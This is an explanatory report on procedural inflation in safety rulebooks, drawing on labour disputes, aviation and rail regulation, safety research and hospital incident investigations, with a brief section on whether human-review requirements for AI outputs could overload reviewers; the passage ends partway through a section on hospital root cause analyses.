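# Procedural inflation: how rules added after incidents make rulebooks impossible to follow, and whether human review of AI repeats the pattern

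## What procedural inflation is

Procedural inflation is growth in the number or length of an organisation's rules, mostly through additions after incidents, with few removals. Safety researchers worry about it because a rulebook can grow until workers cannot obey all of it. They must then skip some rules, and they usually do so without telling anyone. In a form of industrial protest called work-to-rule, employees slow or stop work by obeying the existing rules, which shows how much ordinary work already depends on skipping some of them.

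### Work to rule

Labor Notes' *Working to Rule Builds Pressure from Within* (2005), an article from the American union movement, describes a campaign of this kind among telephone technicians, who slowed their work by following existing rules. The technicians installed and repaired lines, and normally they often disregarded company rules to finish a job quickly. During the campaign, they began each day with a two-person, 20-minute safety check of the truck and followed Department of Transportation regulations to the letter. Their union, the Communications Workers of America, told them in a fact sheet, "Never go by memory, check your reference material".

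Railways are the classic setting for work-to-rule. *Why work-to-rule is a mobilising act on Ukraine's railways* (Arunyan, 2019), an article in a left-wing magazine, reports that railway workers across Ukraine began to follow official quotas and safety instructions strictly in early summer 2018. Drivers refused to complete routes because, they said, their engines were not fit for operation. These rules were hardly fussy, so a rule may well be useful even if workers routinely skip it. Even a very short rulebook is impossible to follow if the railway cannot supply sound engines.

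The best-known argument about what working to rule proves comes from a British railway dispute, *Secretary of State for Employment v ASLEF (No 2)*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1972. The unions had told their members to work to rule, and one rule required drivers to satisfy themselves that the engine was in proper order before driving it. The Canadian labour-law professor Doorey (2011) explains in *The TTC and "Work to Rule"* that a driver can become satisfied quickly or slowly, and that if every driver is slow, the whole system falls hopelessly behind. The drivers ignored another rule, which told them to make every effort to prevent avoidable delay. Their protest was therefore also selective, so "obeying every rule" describes it only loosely.

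Lord Denning, one of the three judges, held that the rules had to be "fitted in sensibly the one with the other" and read in light of how the railway applied them in practice. Read that way, he said, the rules let the railway run efficiently and safely. Workers who chose an unreasonable reading to cause disruption breached their contracts.

Denning's answer is a serious objection to treating every work-to-rule as proof of an *unfollowable rulebook*, meaning a set of rules that nobody can obey in full because they take too much time, contradict each other or are too many to know. On his reading, a driver who gives the engine a brisk look has followed the rule. But the rule set no length of time for the check, so his reading rests on custom, and custom may protect the driver less after an accident, when the same brisk look can be judged a breach. Hale, Heijer and Koornneef (2003), safety researchers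 at Delft University of Technology, observe that investigators commonly start by finding out whether anyone broke a safety rule, and that a breach makes a prima facie case for assigning responsibility.

### Rules, violations and corrective actions

In this report, a rule is an instruction about what a person must or must not do in a given situation. *Human factors*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), defines procedures as agreed safe ways of doing things, including work instructions, method statements and permits to work. One procedure can contain dozens of rules. The number of things a company's staff must do can therefore keep rising while its number of procedures stays the same, and counting documents will miss the growth.

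HSE's guidance on human failure defines an error as an action or decision that the person did not intend, and a violation as a deliberate deviation from a rule or procedure. Pressing the wrong button is an error, while skipping a check to save time is a violation. HSE describes most violations as well-meaning, usually resulting from an intention to get the job done efficiently, and lists unworkable rules among their causes. *Understanding procedural violations using Safety-I and Safety-II*, a study of community pharmacies, uses the term in the same way and notes that some people violate procedures with explicitly good intentions.

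*Selective compliance* means following some applicable rules and leaving out others. It is silent when the person does not report the omission.

A *corrective action* is a change that an organisation orders after an incident, such as a new rule, training or a redesign of the equipment. HSE prefers redesign of the task or equipment as a control on human error, and lists "too much reliance placed on procedures to control risk" among the main ways in which procedures contribute to accidents. Rules are still attractive, partly for good reasons. Provan and Rae (2019), in a chapter for Australian safety professionals, list storing organisational learning as one of the purposes of rules. A rule written after an accident can preserve its lessons after the people who remember the accident have left.

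The same chapter advises on avoiding *safety clutter*, meaning safety procedures, documents and activities that do not make the work itself safer. Clutter and procedural inflation overlap but are not the same, because an organisation could add only useful rules, each written after a real accident, and still end up with more than its staff can follow.

The French safety researcher René Amalberti gave the name *ultra-safe system* to an activity with about one disastrous accident per 10 million events. At that rate, an operator that handles a million events a year would expect one disaster a decade, so it would wait a long time to learn from its own accident record whether a new rule had helped. Amalberti is among those who argue that very safe industries keep adding rules anyway.

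### Three ways a rulebook becomes unfollowable

Time is the most obvious limit. Suppose a warehouse driver works a 480-minute shift and moves 90 pallets at two minutes each, which takes 180 minutes. She must also spend 15 minutes inspecting her forklift at the start of the shift and a minute and a half checking the straps on each pallet. That brings her total to 330 minutes, leaving 150 to spare. Then a load falls, and the warehouse adds a rule that she photograph and log every pallet, which takes two minutes each. Her total is now 510 minutes, so she is 30 minutes short every day, even though no single rule is unreasonable. Her *time budget* compares the working time available with the time that all applicable rules require.

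Contradictions between rules are a different problem, because more time or staff can't resolve them. A laboratory might have a fire rule that staff keep the corridor door shut at all times. After a technician faints from solvent fumes, it adds a rule that staff prop the door open whenever they pour solvent. Anyone who then pours solvent must break one of the two rules. Outright contradictions like this are easy to spot and probably uncommon. Rules that are only in tension, like the drivers' duties to check the engine and to avoid delay, leave more room for judgement and are harder to find by reading the rulebook.

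In the interviews behind *Applying clinical guidelines in general practice*, general practitioners said that guidelines written for one disease at a time were of little value for patients with several, yet they felt pressure to follow all of them. Trying to do so made them lose track of the relevant recommendations, and one called the result "chaos". They also reported a tendency to give up on guidelines altogether, which is worse than following them selectively because the doctor loses the good ones too. The study describes the doctors' experiences and does not measure how many guidelines they abandoned.

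The remaining way is that people don't know a rule exists. An electrician on contract at a chemical plant might face 1,400 pages of site rules, amended by email several times a month. One amendment requires him to test a certain cabinet for gas before he opens it. The test takes thirty seconds and conflicts with no other rule, but he has never heard of it. *Factors affecting healthcare workers’ compliance with social and behavioural infection control measures*, a rapid review of the evidence, found similar problems among hospital staff during outbreaks of infectious disease. Staff often found the guidelines too long and said that protocols changed too frequently for them to keep up. In one of the studies, new guidelines came by email, which staff did not check before work. Participants in many of the same studies also complained of a lack of guidance on how to care for infected patients and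 protect themselves.

The warehouse driver who skips the log commits a violation because she knows the rule, while the electrician commits an error because he doesn't know the rule he breaks. An investigator who searches incident records only for violations will undercount the effects of a rulebook that is too large to know. One who assumes that every departure was deliberate will blame the electrician for something he never chose. HSE similarly warns that people often mistake the results of poor training for violations.

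Making workers learn the rules can also leave them short of time. If the plant orders the electrician to look up every rule before every job, as the telephone union advised its members to do, he will know the rules but finish fewer jobs.

### The claim in four links

The argument that procedural inflation makes rulebooks impossible to follow consists of four claims: organisations add rules after incidents, they seldom remove rules, the rules eventually require more than people can do, and people then silently choose which ones to follow while the records show compliance. Any of these claims could be false even if the others are true, and each needs different evidence.

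| Link | How it could fail | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| An incident produces a rule | Organisations respond with redesign or training, or do nothing | Incident reports and the corrective actions listed in them |
| Organisations seldom remove rules | Regular revision deletes or merges about as many rules as it adds | Dated editions of the same rulebook |
| The total exceeds what people can do | Each worker needs only a small part of the book, or staffing grows with it | Time calculations, searches for conflicting rules, tests of what workers know |
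| People choose silently while records show compliance | Workers refuse openly, report the omission or let the work run late | Anonymous surveys and direct observation, compared with the records |

Hale and colleagues write that tragic accidents in unregulated activities often lead to new rules, so that hill walking, canoeing and swimming come to be regulated like the traditionally dangerous occupations. This is an observation by experienced researchers, not a count, and it doesn't cover how many of those rules survive.

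The third link can hold without the first two. The Ukrainian drivers could not follow the rules with the engines they had, regardless of how old the rules were or whether accidents had prompted them. The fourth link did not hold in their case, because they protested by refusing in public.

Silence about noncompliance is a matter of degree. *Exploring the solutions to the inherent perils of (the multitude of) guidelines* reports that hospital boards have struggled to ensure that staff comply with guidelines and other norms. The 28 participants in its three focus groups, who included people who write, enforce and work under these norms, acknowledged the problem freely. One of their proposals was to cap the number of quality indicators for hospitals. But people in a focus group may admit in general terms what no one would enter on a form about a particular patient.

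Evidence that people break rules is the easiest to misread. In *Rule Breaking in Organizations*, a review across the social sciences, Gill calls rule breaking widespread in workplaces and sorts the explanations for it into four types. People skip rules for gain, for instance, and would do so even if the rulebook were one page long. A survey in which half the staff admit to omitting a check is weak evidence of procedural inflation unless something connects the omission to the size of the rulebook.

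Even if all four links in the chain hold, that would not show that added rules make work less safe. Staff who cannot do everything may drop the least useful checks and keep the most useful, so a new rule could still help despite the overload. Determining the effect on safety requires comparing outcomes before and after a change, or between groups with and without it.

### Inflation and drift

Safety researchers more often discuss a related idea, *practical drift*. Scott Snook coined the term in his analysis of the accidental shooting down of two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, in which 26 peacekeepers died. *Practical drift and writing safety rules*, an article in the safety trade magazine ISHN, quotes his definition of it as the "slow, steady uncoupling of local practice from written procedures." In practical drift the work changes, whereas in procedural inflation the rules change, so staff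 may do exactly what they did ten years ago and be further out of compliance every year. Amalberti's term *migration* is close to Snook's, because it describes everyday practice gradually moving outside the written rules until the departure becomes normal.

An auditor who compares today's practice with today's rulebook will find a gap whether the work has drifted or the rules have grown. Telling which happened requires old rulebooks and some record of old practice. The difference matters because retraining may bring drifting work back to a sound procedure, but it doesn't help a worker who is thirty minutes short of the time the rules require.

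How people interpret the gap between rules and work also depends on what they think rules are for. *Working to rule, or working safely?*, a review of research on workplace safety rules since 1986, contrasts two views. In the first, rules are fixed limits that management imposes on operators, and violations are bad behaviour to suppress. In the second, operators are experts, and much of their competence lies in adapting rules to the situation. People who hold the first view tend to see drift wherever work and rules differ, while those who hold the second more readily suspect the rules.

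Inflation and drift can feed each other. After an incident, investigators find a gap between practice and procedure, and the organisation adds a rule to close it. The longer rulebook then forces staff to skip something else. If nothing goes wrong, the new omission becomes normal practice until another incident leads investigators to it. But many departures from procedure have other causes. A Flight Safety Foundation article on drift in aircraft maintenance reports that deviations from approved procedures remain a leading cause of maintenance-related accidents. The first reason it discusses is that sometimes no written procedure exists, or the mechanic cannot get hold of it. Where no procedure exists, the remedy is to write one.

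### Human review of AI

A *human-review requirement* is a rule that a person must check or approve an AI system's output or action. Lawmakers and companies can add such requirements after incidents, as they do other safety rules, and each one takes up some of a reviewer's limited time. They therefore raise the same question of whether reviewers can do all the required checking and, if not, whether a recorded approval is still evidence that somebody looked.

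## Amalberti's argument, its allies and its critics

René Amalberti trained as a doctor, moved into cognitive psychology, and until 1999 headed safety and human factors at the Joint Aviation Authorities, which then wrote common aviation rules for much of Europe. He had therefore watched a rulebook grow as a regulator. He wrote about that growth in a 2001 article, *The paradoxes of almost totally safe transportation systems*, which describes the safest forms of transport as over-regulated and rigid.

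Amalberti, Auroy and colleagues (2005) wrote a blunter version for doctors in *Five System Barriers to Achieving Ultrasafe Health Care*. They report that European aviation regulators were issuing more than 200 new policies, guidance documents and rules a year, although the worldwide accident rate of commercial aviation had been flat for years at about one per million. Regulators discarded no rules because little was known about which ones kept aircraft safe. The accumulated rules became difficult to apply, and pilots broke more of them.

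The article calls the regulations difficult to apply but does not claim that obeying all of them is impossible. It attributes the extra violations to growing legal pressure and does not mention a shortage of time. It does not explain how legal pressure would lead pilots to break more rules, and it gives no count of violations.

### Why rules multiply late in an industry's life

In *Navigating Safety*, Amalberti (2013) attributes the accumulation of rules to the age of the industry. He divides the life of a technology into phases, borrowing from Hughes's work on the growth of electric power. At first, accidents mostly kill the few inventors who take the risks. Over the next several decades, engineers standardise the product and sell it widely, and almost every technical improvement also makes it safer. The public forgives a great deal in this period because it can see the technology getting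 better. Amalberti writes that airliners between 1935 and 1955 were more dangerous than the last Zeppelins, yet air travel kept growing. Courts are lenient too, since a company can plead that nobody knew enough to prevent the accident.

Eventually progress slows. A company can no longer promise that the next model will solve the problem, and people begin to see each remaining accident as a sign that somebody put another goal ahead of safety. Accidents are rare by now, but each one brings lawsuits, press coverage and political demands. Regulators and managers respond with the methods that worked in earlier decades, adding protocols, audits and rules, many of them written in response to a single event. The organisation spends a growing share of its resources on controlling itself, which is hardly noticeable at first but later causes friction over staff. Amalberti adds that people take fewer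 wrong actions but omit more necessary ones. A longer list of required steps would have that effect, because it gives people more to forget.

Blame helps explain why organizations add rules faster than they remove them. Amalberti argues that as a system becomes safer, people more readily look for someone to hold responsible when an accident happens, and managers respond by adding procedures to protect themselves. The same fear of blame would also discourage them from removing rules, since they can expect blame if an accident follows and no credit otherwise.

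Fear of repeating the last accident can also divert money from larger dangers. After a fire in the Mont Blanc tunnel killed 39 people in 1999, France spent about 50 million euros on a small number of Alpine tunnels. According to Amalberti, this was more than the state spent on all road safety over the same period, when more than 8,000 people a year were dying on French roads. He notes that the imbalance shrank once President Chirac made road safety a priority.

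The life cycle is the weakest part of Amalberti's argument. He chose the cases that illustrate it, and he admits that one of them, the collapse of film photography at Kodak, was not really a safety cycle. He attributes the end of airships after the *Hindenburg* burned to flammable hydrogen and the press, and his explanation involves no build-up of rules. He also expects satellite-guided aircraft to replace piloted airliners around 2030 to 2040. His narrower claim, that rules multiply when accidents become rare and intolerable, does not depend on the life cycle and can be tested on its own with dated counts of rules.

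### The charter airlines of 2005

Amalberti's main illustration of the late phase is holiday charter flights. In August 2005 French television showed a run of air accidents. An Air France jet crashed at Toronto, and everyone survived. A chartered plane ditched off Palermo, and 23 of the 39 people aboard lived. A Helios Airways jet hit a mountain near Athens, and on 16 August a West Caribbean Airlines charter crashed in Venezuela with French passengers from Martinique, almost all of them from one village. The French civil aviation authority announced stricter controls on charter airlines and published a list of companies to avoid.

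In the following months, passengers who learned that a malfunction had delayed their charter flight sometimes refused to board or demanded to get off, and then argued about refunds. Amalberti writes that technical analysis of these cases showed the companies were applying the regulations strictly, which they had not done before. Crews no longer accepted minor risks. They followed the procedure and told both the authorities and the passengers about malfunctions. Within two years some of the companies, annoyed at the reaction, had gone back to disclosing as little as possible to either.

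The episode offers a plausible reason why a company might stop talking about its safety problems, but it is a poor example of a rulebook that is impossible to follow. The crews did follow the rules, and neither lack of time nor contradictory rules stopped them. Admitting a fault became riskier because customers punished the companies that did so. Amalberti does not name the companies, say how many reverted, or say whether they went back to breaking the technical rules or only to keeping quiet. He also cites no document for the technical analysis.

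The example also fits poorly with his own ranking of industries. Amalberti and colleagues put charter airlines among small industries with a rate of catastrophe near one in 10,000, about a hundred times the rate for large aviation companies. A slide from a later talk, *Patient Safety, Present and Future* (Amalberti, 2016), again lists chartered flights separately from scheduled civil aviation. So by his own ranking, the charter companies of 2005 had not reached the stage at which extra rules stop helping.

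### Where more rules still help

Amalberti's central point is that the value of another rule depends on how safe the activity already is. He does not oppose rules in general. Amalberti and colleagues express this dependence as a series of barriers, which are features of an activity that limit its safety until people change them. The table combines their article with the figures in Amalberti's book.

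| What caps safety | Roughly where | Example | What lifts the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on performance | One death per 100 exposures (2005 article) or per 1,000 (book) | Himalayan climbers; a fishing skipper who stays at sea in a force 10 storm | Limits on when work may go ahead |
| Each worker pursues a personal goal | One per 10,000 | A surgeon four hours late finishes the list and sends a patient to a thinly staffed ward at midnight | Less individual freedom, more teamwork |
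| Workers sell their personal skill | One per 10,000 | Patients choose a surgeon by name | Standard practice, so that any qualified person will do |
| Managers and professionals protect themselves | No single figure | Controls on French blood donation after the HIV scandal | Someone senior weighs the side effects of each new constraint |
| Rules have accumulated | About one per million | European aviation regulation | Simplification, and removal of rules that do not help |

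Activities near the top of the table get safer when people accept more constraint, and the advice reverses only in the last rows. The 2005 article places most of medicine near the top and argues that health care has not yet mastered even the limit on performance. A hospital manager who cited Amalberti as grounds for cutting protocols on a surgical ward would therefore be misreading him. The article also defines ultra-safe systems more loosely than he usually does, including activities with fewer than one catastrophe per 100,000 exposures.

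The figures are rough and not always comparable. Amalberti and his co-authors say they reason from the relative ranking of industries, not precise values, and the top row differs by a factor of ten in the book. An "exposure" may be a climb, a flight or an operation. The most striking comparison, between surgeons at about one death in 10,000 and anaesthetists at close to one in a million, is not like for like, because the anaesthetic figure covers only healthy patients.

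More seriously, the ranking compares different industries at one time. It shows that very safe industries are heavily regulated, but not that any of them would become safer, or even stay as safe, with fewer rules. That part of the argument depends mostly on European aviation, where the accident rate stayed flat while rules multiplied. The rate would also have stayed flat if each new rule had offset a new risk, such as heavier traffic.

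The best evidence in the article that protective rules can do harm comes from blood transfusion. Restrictions on donors and blood collection cut the transmission of HIV and hepatitis viruses about tenfold. They also excluded many donors and made giving blood slower, and doctors became reluctant to transfuse. According to Amalberti and colleagues, severe anaemia then reappeared in France, where it had essentially vanished. Statistics on infected blood would not include this harm, because it fell on patients who never received a transfusion. The example doesn't settle whether the restrictions did more harm than good.

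### Safety by rules and safety by expertise

Why should another rule ever make matters worse? Amalberti's answer is an equation:

*total safety = controlled safety + managed safety*

Controlled safety comes from prohibitions, limits and legal requirements, while managed safety comes from workers' ability to adapt to the unforeseen. A deep-sea fishing skipper has few rules and a great deal of managed safety, because adapting to exceptional conditions is his ordinary work. A scheduled airline has many rules and little managed safety. People who always work inside procedures lose practice at working without them, so another rule raises total safety only if the control it adds outweighs the expertise it erodes. Amalberti knows of no way to keep both kinds of safety at their maximum.

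His example is two events in 1995 involving Airbus A310s. One crashed after taking off from Bucharest, when a distracted or busy crew let it bank too far. The crew of another, approaching Paris, found it in an unexpected attitude and recovered it with difficulty and luck. Both inquiries pointed out that pilots of modern aircraft had too little training in difficult manoeuvres. The civil aviation authorities nevertheless declined to bring back manual flying training for such exceptional cases. They preferred better warnings and more automation, because they had worked for years to get rid of "heroes" who departed from standard procedures.

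The authorities may have been right, and Amalberti concedes that civil aviation has one of the best safety records in the world. His equation has no units, and he measures neither term, so a regulator can use it to think about the trade-off but not to determine which side of the optimum an industry is on. That would require comparing how crews with and without extra practice in manual flying handle rare emergencies, and checking whether the practice leads them to improvise on ordinary flights.

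Amalberti is more useful on how the safest industries make their rules possible to follow. He distinguishes refusing or delaying a job until conditions are right, doing it by the recommended procedure, and improvising because no procedure fits the conditions. In aviation he puts the shares at 40 per cent refusal, 55 per cent procedure and 2 to 5 per cent improvisation. For medicine he gives 5 to 10 per cent refusal, 40 per cent procedure and 55 per cent improvisation. He cites no source for these numbers, which are best read as an expert's guess, but the two fields do differ in kind. When an Icelandic volcano erupted in 2010, the authorities grounded aircraft at once, so pilots did not have to work out how to follow the rules inside an ash cloud. An emergency department cannot turn patients away until conditions improve. If it copies the airlines' rules without their power to refuse work,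 its staff will often be unable to follow them.

### Migration

Amalberti attributes migration to rules that leave too little room for the output the company wants. Designers first define the limits of safe operation on paper. Then the company asks for more work with fewer people, at first only at busy times. Somebody departs from a procedure to cope, nothing goes wrong, and output rises. Supervisors tolerate the departure and may even reward it, for instance by letting the team set its own timetable. People gradually stop reporting it, because a report would disrupt a habit that suits both the company and its staff. Amalberti calls this practice "illegal-normal" and estimates that it can affect 40 to 50 per cent of existing procedures in organisations under economic pressure.

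Amalberti does not regard all departures from the rules as dangerous. He worries about a further migration, in which a few individuals treat the tolerated departures as permission to depart from the rules in all their work. These people are often admired high performers, so their managers are reluctant to correct them until an accident happens.

Amalberti also holds that violations increase automatically as safety improves. This is partly true by definition, because violations require rules, and a stricter limit turns some existing practice into a violation. If a depot cuts its speed limit from 20 to 15 kilometres an hour, a driver who has always done 18 becomes a violator without changing speed. A rising number of violations therefore doesn't prove that the work has become more dangerous. Field studies of rule-breaking are a better guide to whether people adjust to a new limit or carry on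 as before than the book's figure of 40 to 50 per cent, for which it gives no survey or observation.

Ten rules would produce migration if they were too strict for the required output, while a thousand undemanding rules might not. The argument therefore supports the claim that people depart from rules that do not fit their work, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of the number of rules.

Amalberti's argument explains why a common response to violations can backfire. In *The Keys to a Successful Systemic Approach to Risk Management*, the third chapter of his book, Amalberti (2013) describes managers who find a gap between practice and procedure and assume that the procedure must be right. They tighten it, or press staff harder to comply. But suppose a depot's delivery schedule forces drivers to do 18. Lowering the speed limit to 10 would then widen the gap, and enforcing it would only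 make the drivers hide their speed. He advises organisations to revise their rules regularly and sometimes to relax them. He goes too far, though, in writing that organisations must never respond to migration (drift away from the rules) by reinforcing a rule. Some drivers speed to get home early, and a firmly enforced limit could well work on them. His remedy for extreme deviators, in which colleagues under local managers watch and correct each other, is also a form of enforcement.

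Amalberti argues that better training will not cure migration, because skilled workers grow confident from past successes and move further from the rules. This is plausible for experienced people who know a rule and think they can do without it, but it does not apply to workers who break a rule because nobody told them about it.

### Permitted actions that no longer cover the job

Amalberti stops short of saying that people cannot obey the whole rulebook. James Reason, the British psychologist best known for the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, goes further in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). After each accident or near miss, he argues, organisations amend their procedures to prohibit the actions that contributed to it. Each amendment narrows the range of permitted actions without narrowing the range of actions workers need to do the job. In less than ideal conditions,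 the permitted actions may eventually no longer include everything the job requires, and a worker can then finish it only by violating a procedure.

Suppose a maintenance crew can drain an indoor tank with a hand pump, with an electric pump, or through a valve at the bottom. After a worker strains his back, the company bans the hand pump. After a spark near some solvent, it bans the electric pump indoors, and after a spill, it requires two people at the valve. Each rule is reasonable, and no two contradict each other. The day crew can follow them all without difficulty, but a worker alone on the night shift has no permitted way to drain the tank.

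Reason's claim is only about poor conditions, and the day crew can still follow the rules. Reason also assumes that the job has to be done. The night worker could leave the tank full until morning, and a safety manager might say that this is what the rules are for. But the worker has that choice only if the company will accept the delay.

The argument rests on logic, and no one has shown by counting that permitted actions shrink in this way across a whole industry. They can also increase, because new equipment brings new permitted methods, and a company that bans the hand pump may buy a safer one. In *Safety paradoxes* (2000), Reason gives profit as another motive for leaving the permitted range. He argues that in many industries the zone close to the "edge" between relative safety and unacceptable danger is both the riskiest and the most profitable. A worker found breaking the rules may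 have had no permitted way to do the job, or may have had one that was slower and less lucrative. Telling these cases apart requires checking the permitted alternatives.

Amalberti writes that France and other southern European countries issue safety rules they know the industry cannot yet follow, as an incentive to improve, and that the exceptions they grant often become permanent. He says American and British regulators avoid making a rule until most of the industry can follow it, and rely on recommendations in the meantime.

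Amalberti compares how France and the United States introduced crew resource management, the training of flight crews in teamwork and communication. A French decree of March 1993 required airlines to develop such courses at short notice and prescribed them in detail. When Amalberti wrote, Air France, which had had a course since 1992, was still the only French airline with a compliant one, and a 2006 study found the certification of French airlines erratic. The American regulator recommended the training in 1988 but made no formal rule until 2001. By 1993 more than 70 per cent of American airlines offered it. The contrast may suggest that recommending the training worked better than requiring it, but United Airlines had started its programme in 1982, so the Americans had a head start unrelated to the form of regulation.

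### Bureaucracy, and too few accidents to learn from

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *The bureaucratization of safety* (2014), he attributes the growth of safety paperwork to legislation, changes in liability, the contracting-out of work, and technology that makes it cheap to collect and store data. These causes can add paperwork even when there has been no accident. For example, a firm that hires ten contractors may ask each for a written safety plan because its lawyers want one. If Dekker is right, a company could end up with an inflated rulebook even if it responded to every incident with a redesign instead of a new rule.

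Dekker grants that bureaucracy has reduced harm and made safety work more uniform and transparent, but he argues that it brings diminishing returns while its drawbacks continue. He describes organisations that manage their injury numbers instead of their hazards, and workers who lose the freedom to adapt and innovate. The article combines other people's studies with his own argument. He makes a good case that these side effects occur but does not measure how often they outweigh the benefits.

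A study of Norwegian railways offers a more exact test of some of these ideas. Elvik and Voll (2014), in *Challenges of improving safety in very safe transport systems*, took up the points of Amalberti's 2001 article and applied them to fifty years of accident data. They modelled the expected number of accidents in a period *t* as

*λ(t) = α × k(t) × exp(βt)*

where *k(t)* is the distance that trains travelled, *α* is a scaling constant, and *β* is the rate at which risk changes over time. A negative *β* means that each train-kilometre is getting safer. From 1962 to 2011 the trend in accidents per train-kilometre fell by more than 80 per cent, and for most types of accident the annual decline was between 3 and 5 per cent.

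This fits badly with the idea that very safe systems stop improving. The rate rose in 2010 and 2011, but the paper suggests this may be only a return to normal after four unusually good years. The paper did not count rules, so its data can't show whether they contributed to the improvement.

Their figures do support Amalberti's explanation of why nobody removes a rule. Elvik and Voll estimate that Norway could expect 0.171 fatal train accidents in 2011, or about one every six years. If a new rule halved this risk, and accidents occur independently, the chance of ten years without a fatal accident would rise from about 18 per cent to about 43 per cent. A regulator who added the rule and then saw ten such years would have learned very little about whether it works, and one who abolished a useful rule could well see the same result and conclude that the rule was unnecessary. Keeping every old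 rule is therefore a cautious policy, even though the rulebook grows.

Railways study events less serious than accidents, such as a train passing a red signal by a few metres. Amalberti and colleagues argue that in very safe systems people forget to report accidents because reporting loses its relevance. In Norway, however, reports of incidents on main lines rose from 2,722 in 2002 to 15,995 in 2011. Elvik and Voll could not tell whether the increase reflected more hazards, more alert staff or greater willingness to report. Their data show no sign that Norwegian staff were losing interest in reporting, so a good safety record evidently does not always lead people to stop reporting incidents.

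### The case for compliance

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who has written books about several major industrial disasters, defends rules in industries where a single mistake can kill many people. In *Risk-management and rule-compliance* (2011), he argues that risk assessment and detailed rules complement each other, contrary to a common view that companies should assess their risks and decide what is reasonable instead of following detailed rules. He argues that a general duty to manage risk gives almost no guidance to someone deciding whether to shut down a unit. That person needs a rule, such as a maximum level in a vessel, so companies should turn their risk assessments into such rules wherever they can.

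Hopkins addresses a weakness in the arguments of Amalberti and Reason, who tend to describe rules as obstacles to getting the job done. He describes how a rule can protect a worker who wants to stop. An operator who shuts down on personal judgement has to defend the lost production to a manager, while one who shuts down at a written limit can point to the limit. The two-person rule likewise puts the night worker beside the full tank in a stronger position, provided that the company honours it.

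Among Hopkins's cases is the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers after operators overfilled a tower during start-up. Investigators from the US Chemical Safety Board found that earlier crews had also often departed from the start-up procedure, and that the procedure was out of date. Defenders of rules can point out that keeping to the level limit would have prevented the overfilling. Amalberti could cite the same findings as a clear example of migration, and ask why the company had let its procedure drift so far from practice. The two readings are compatible. A general argument against having too many rules gives no reason to drop the level limit, which mattered more to the refinery's workers than all the other rules on the site.

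Hopkins's argument is strongest where engineers know the dangerous limit in advance and can state it as a number. It is weaker where conditions vary too much for anyone to write a rule, as in much of emergency medicine. He also defends particular rules without addressing their total number, and five thousand well-founded limits may be much harder to follow than fifty.

Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at MIT, objects to how critics of rules describe the industries they criticise. She mainly criticises Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher who contrasts two approaches, Safety-I and Safety-II. In Safety-I, safety means that as few things as possible go wrong, and managers see people mainly as a source of error to control through prescribed procedures. In Safety-II, it means that as many things as possible go right, and people's ability to adjust their work is the main resource.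 The contrast appeals to opponents of procedural inflation because it makes heavy reliance on rules look outdated.

In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) replies that in 40 years of safety engineering she has hardly ever met Safety-I as Hollnagel defines it, except perhaps in a few of the least sophisticated organisations. She helped to write reports on the *Columbia* space shuttle, Texas City and the Deepwater Horizon oil rig. She also argues that Hollnagel confuses the safety of products and large systems, such as aircraft and automobiles, with workplace safety, which she considers an almost totally different field.

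Leveson's objection bears on rules indirectly. Much of what makes an aircraft safe is built into its design rather than given to the crew as instructions, so the length of the crew's manual is a poor measure of how the industry pursues safety. A refinery may also have forty pointless rules on holding handrails and parking in reverse and still have too few on the liquid level in a tower, so excess in one area is not evidence of excess in another. Like Amalberti, however, she argues from long experience, and neither offers a survey of what organisations do.

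Amalberti shares some of her worry about careless generalisation. He reviewed 2,072 articles on safety models published in eight journals between 1990 and 2010, and found that 1,547 of them concerned five fields: nuclear power, aviation, chemicals, offshore work and construction. Only 42 were original studies of skilled trades such as mining and fishing. So most advice about rules comes from industries that can support many rules, and whose accidents are not typical of those that kill most people at work.

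### Between the two models

*Working to rule, or working safely?*, a review by Andrew Hale and David Borys, describes two models that match the two sides of this dispute. Model 1 treats rules as fixed limits, while Model 2 treats them as something expert operators adapt. Hopkins's maximum levels belong to Model 1. Hollnagel's Safety-II and Amalberti's managed safety belong to Model 2, although Amalberti's advice to less safe industries fits Model 1.

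In the companion article to their review, Hale and Borys propose a cycle of rule management, in which an organisation writes a rule, watches what people do with it, and changes the rule or the practice depending on what it finds. They want the people who must follow a rule to help write it. They consider it even more important that these people keep discussing the rule with their supervisors afterwards, and that the supervisors take problems up with the technical, safety and legal experts. The organisation treats a deviation as information, which may reveal a bad habit or a bad rule. This avoids both the manager's assumption that the procedure must be right and Amalberti's advice never to reinforce it.

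The form of a rule also affects how much room it leaves for judgment. Amalberti borrows Hale and Swuste's distinction between rules that set a target, such as a maximum concentration of a toxic substance; rules that require a process, such as an airline's duty to have a feedback system; and rules that prescribe a specific act, such as wearing goggles. An organisation could prescribe acts for the few hazards with a known fatal limit and set targets elsewhere. But somebody must work out how to meet a target, and meeting a one-line target can take more time than following twenty instructions. Replacing instructions with targets may therefore shorten a rulebook without making it easier to follow.

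Hale and Borys proposed their cycle for testing in the field. It supplies a reason and an occasion for removing rules, which Amalberti's regulators lacked. Its weaknesses are practical. It assumes that workers will tell a supervisor which rules they break, although that admission may count against them after an accident. The regular discussions also take working time, which is scarcest where the rules no longer fit.

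## Rule counts and incident reports: how rules accumulate

Hospitals provide some of the best evidence on whether incidents produce rules, because many of them must investigate serious incidents and write down what they intend to change. The usual method is root cause analysis, in which a small team reconstructs an event, identifies what contributed to it and proposes changes to prevent a recurrence. Since 1997, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has required this analysis after the most serious events. Researchers can therefore collect the proposals and sort them by type.

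### What hospitals propose after an incident

Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, examined 302 investigations by one 750-bed American teaching hospital between 2001 and 2008. In almost two-thirds of them the team proposed no change. The other 106 investigations produced 499 proposals, or 4.7 each. (The abstract gives 731, but the article's percentages fit only the smaller number.)

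Training was the largest category, with 100 proposals. Another 98 changed a process. For example, after a patient stopped breathing on the way from intensive care to a scan, the hospital wrote an algorithm for deciding who was stable enough to move. The next largest category was policy reinforcement, the researchers' term for reminding staff of an existing rule. After a surgical team left a sponge inside a patient, the investigators concluded that the policy on counting sponges was effective as written, and proposed re-emphasising it at staff meetings.

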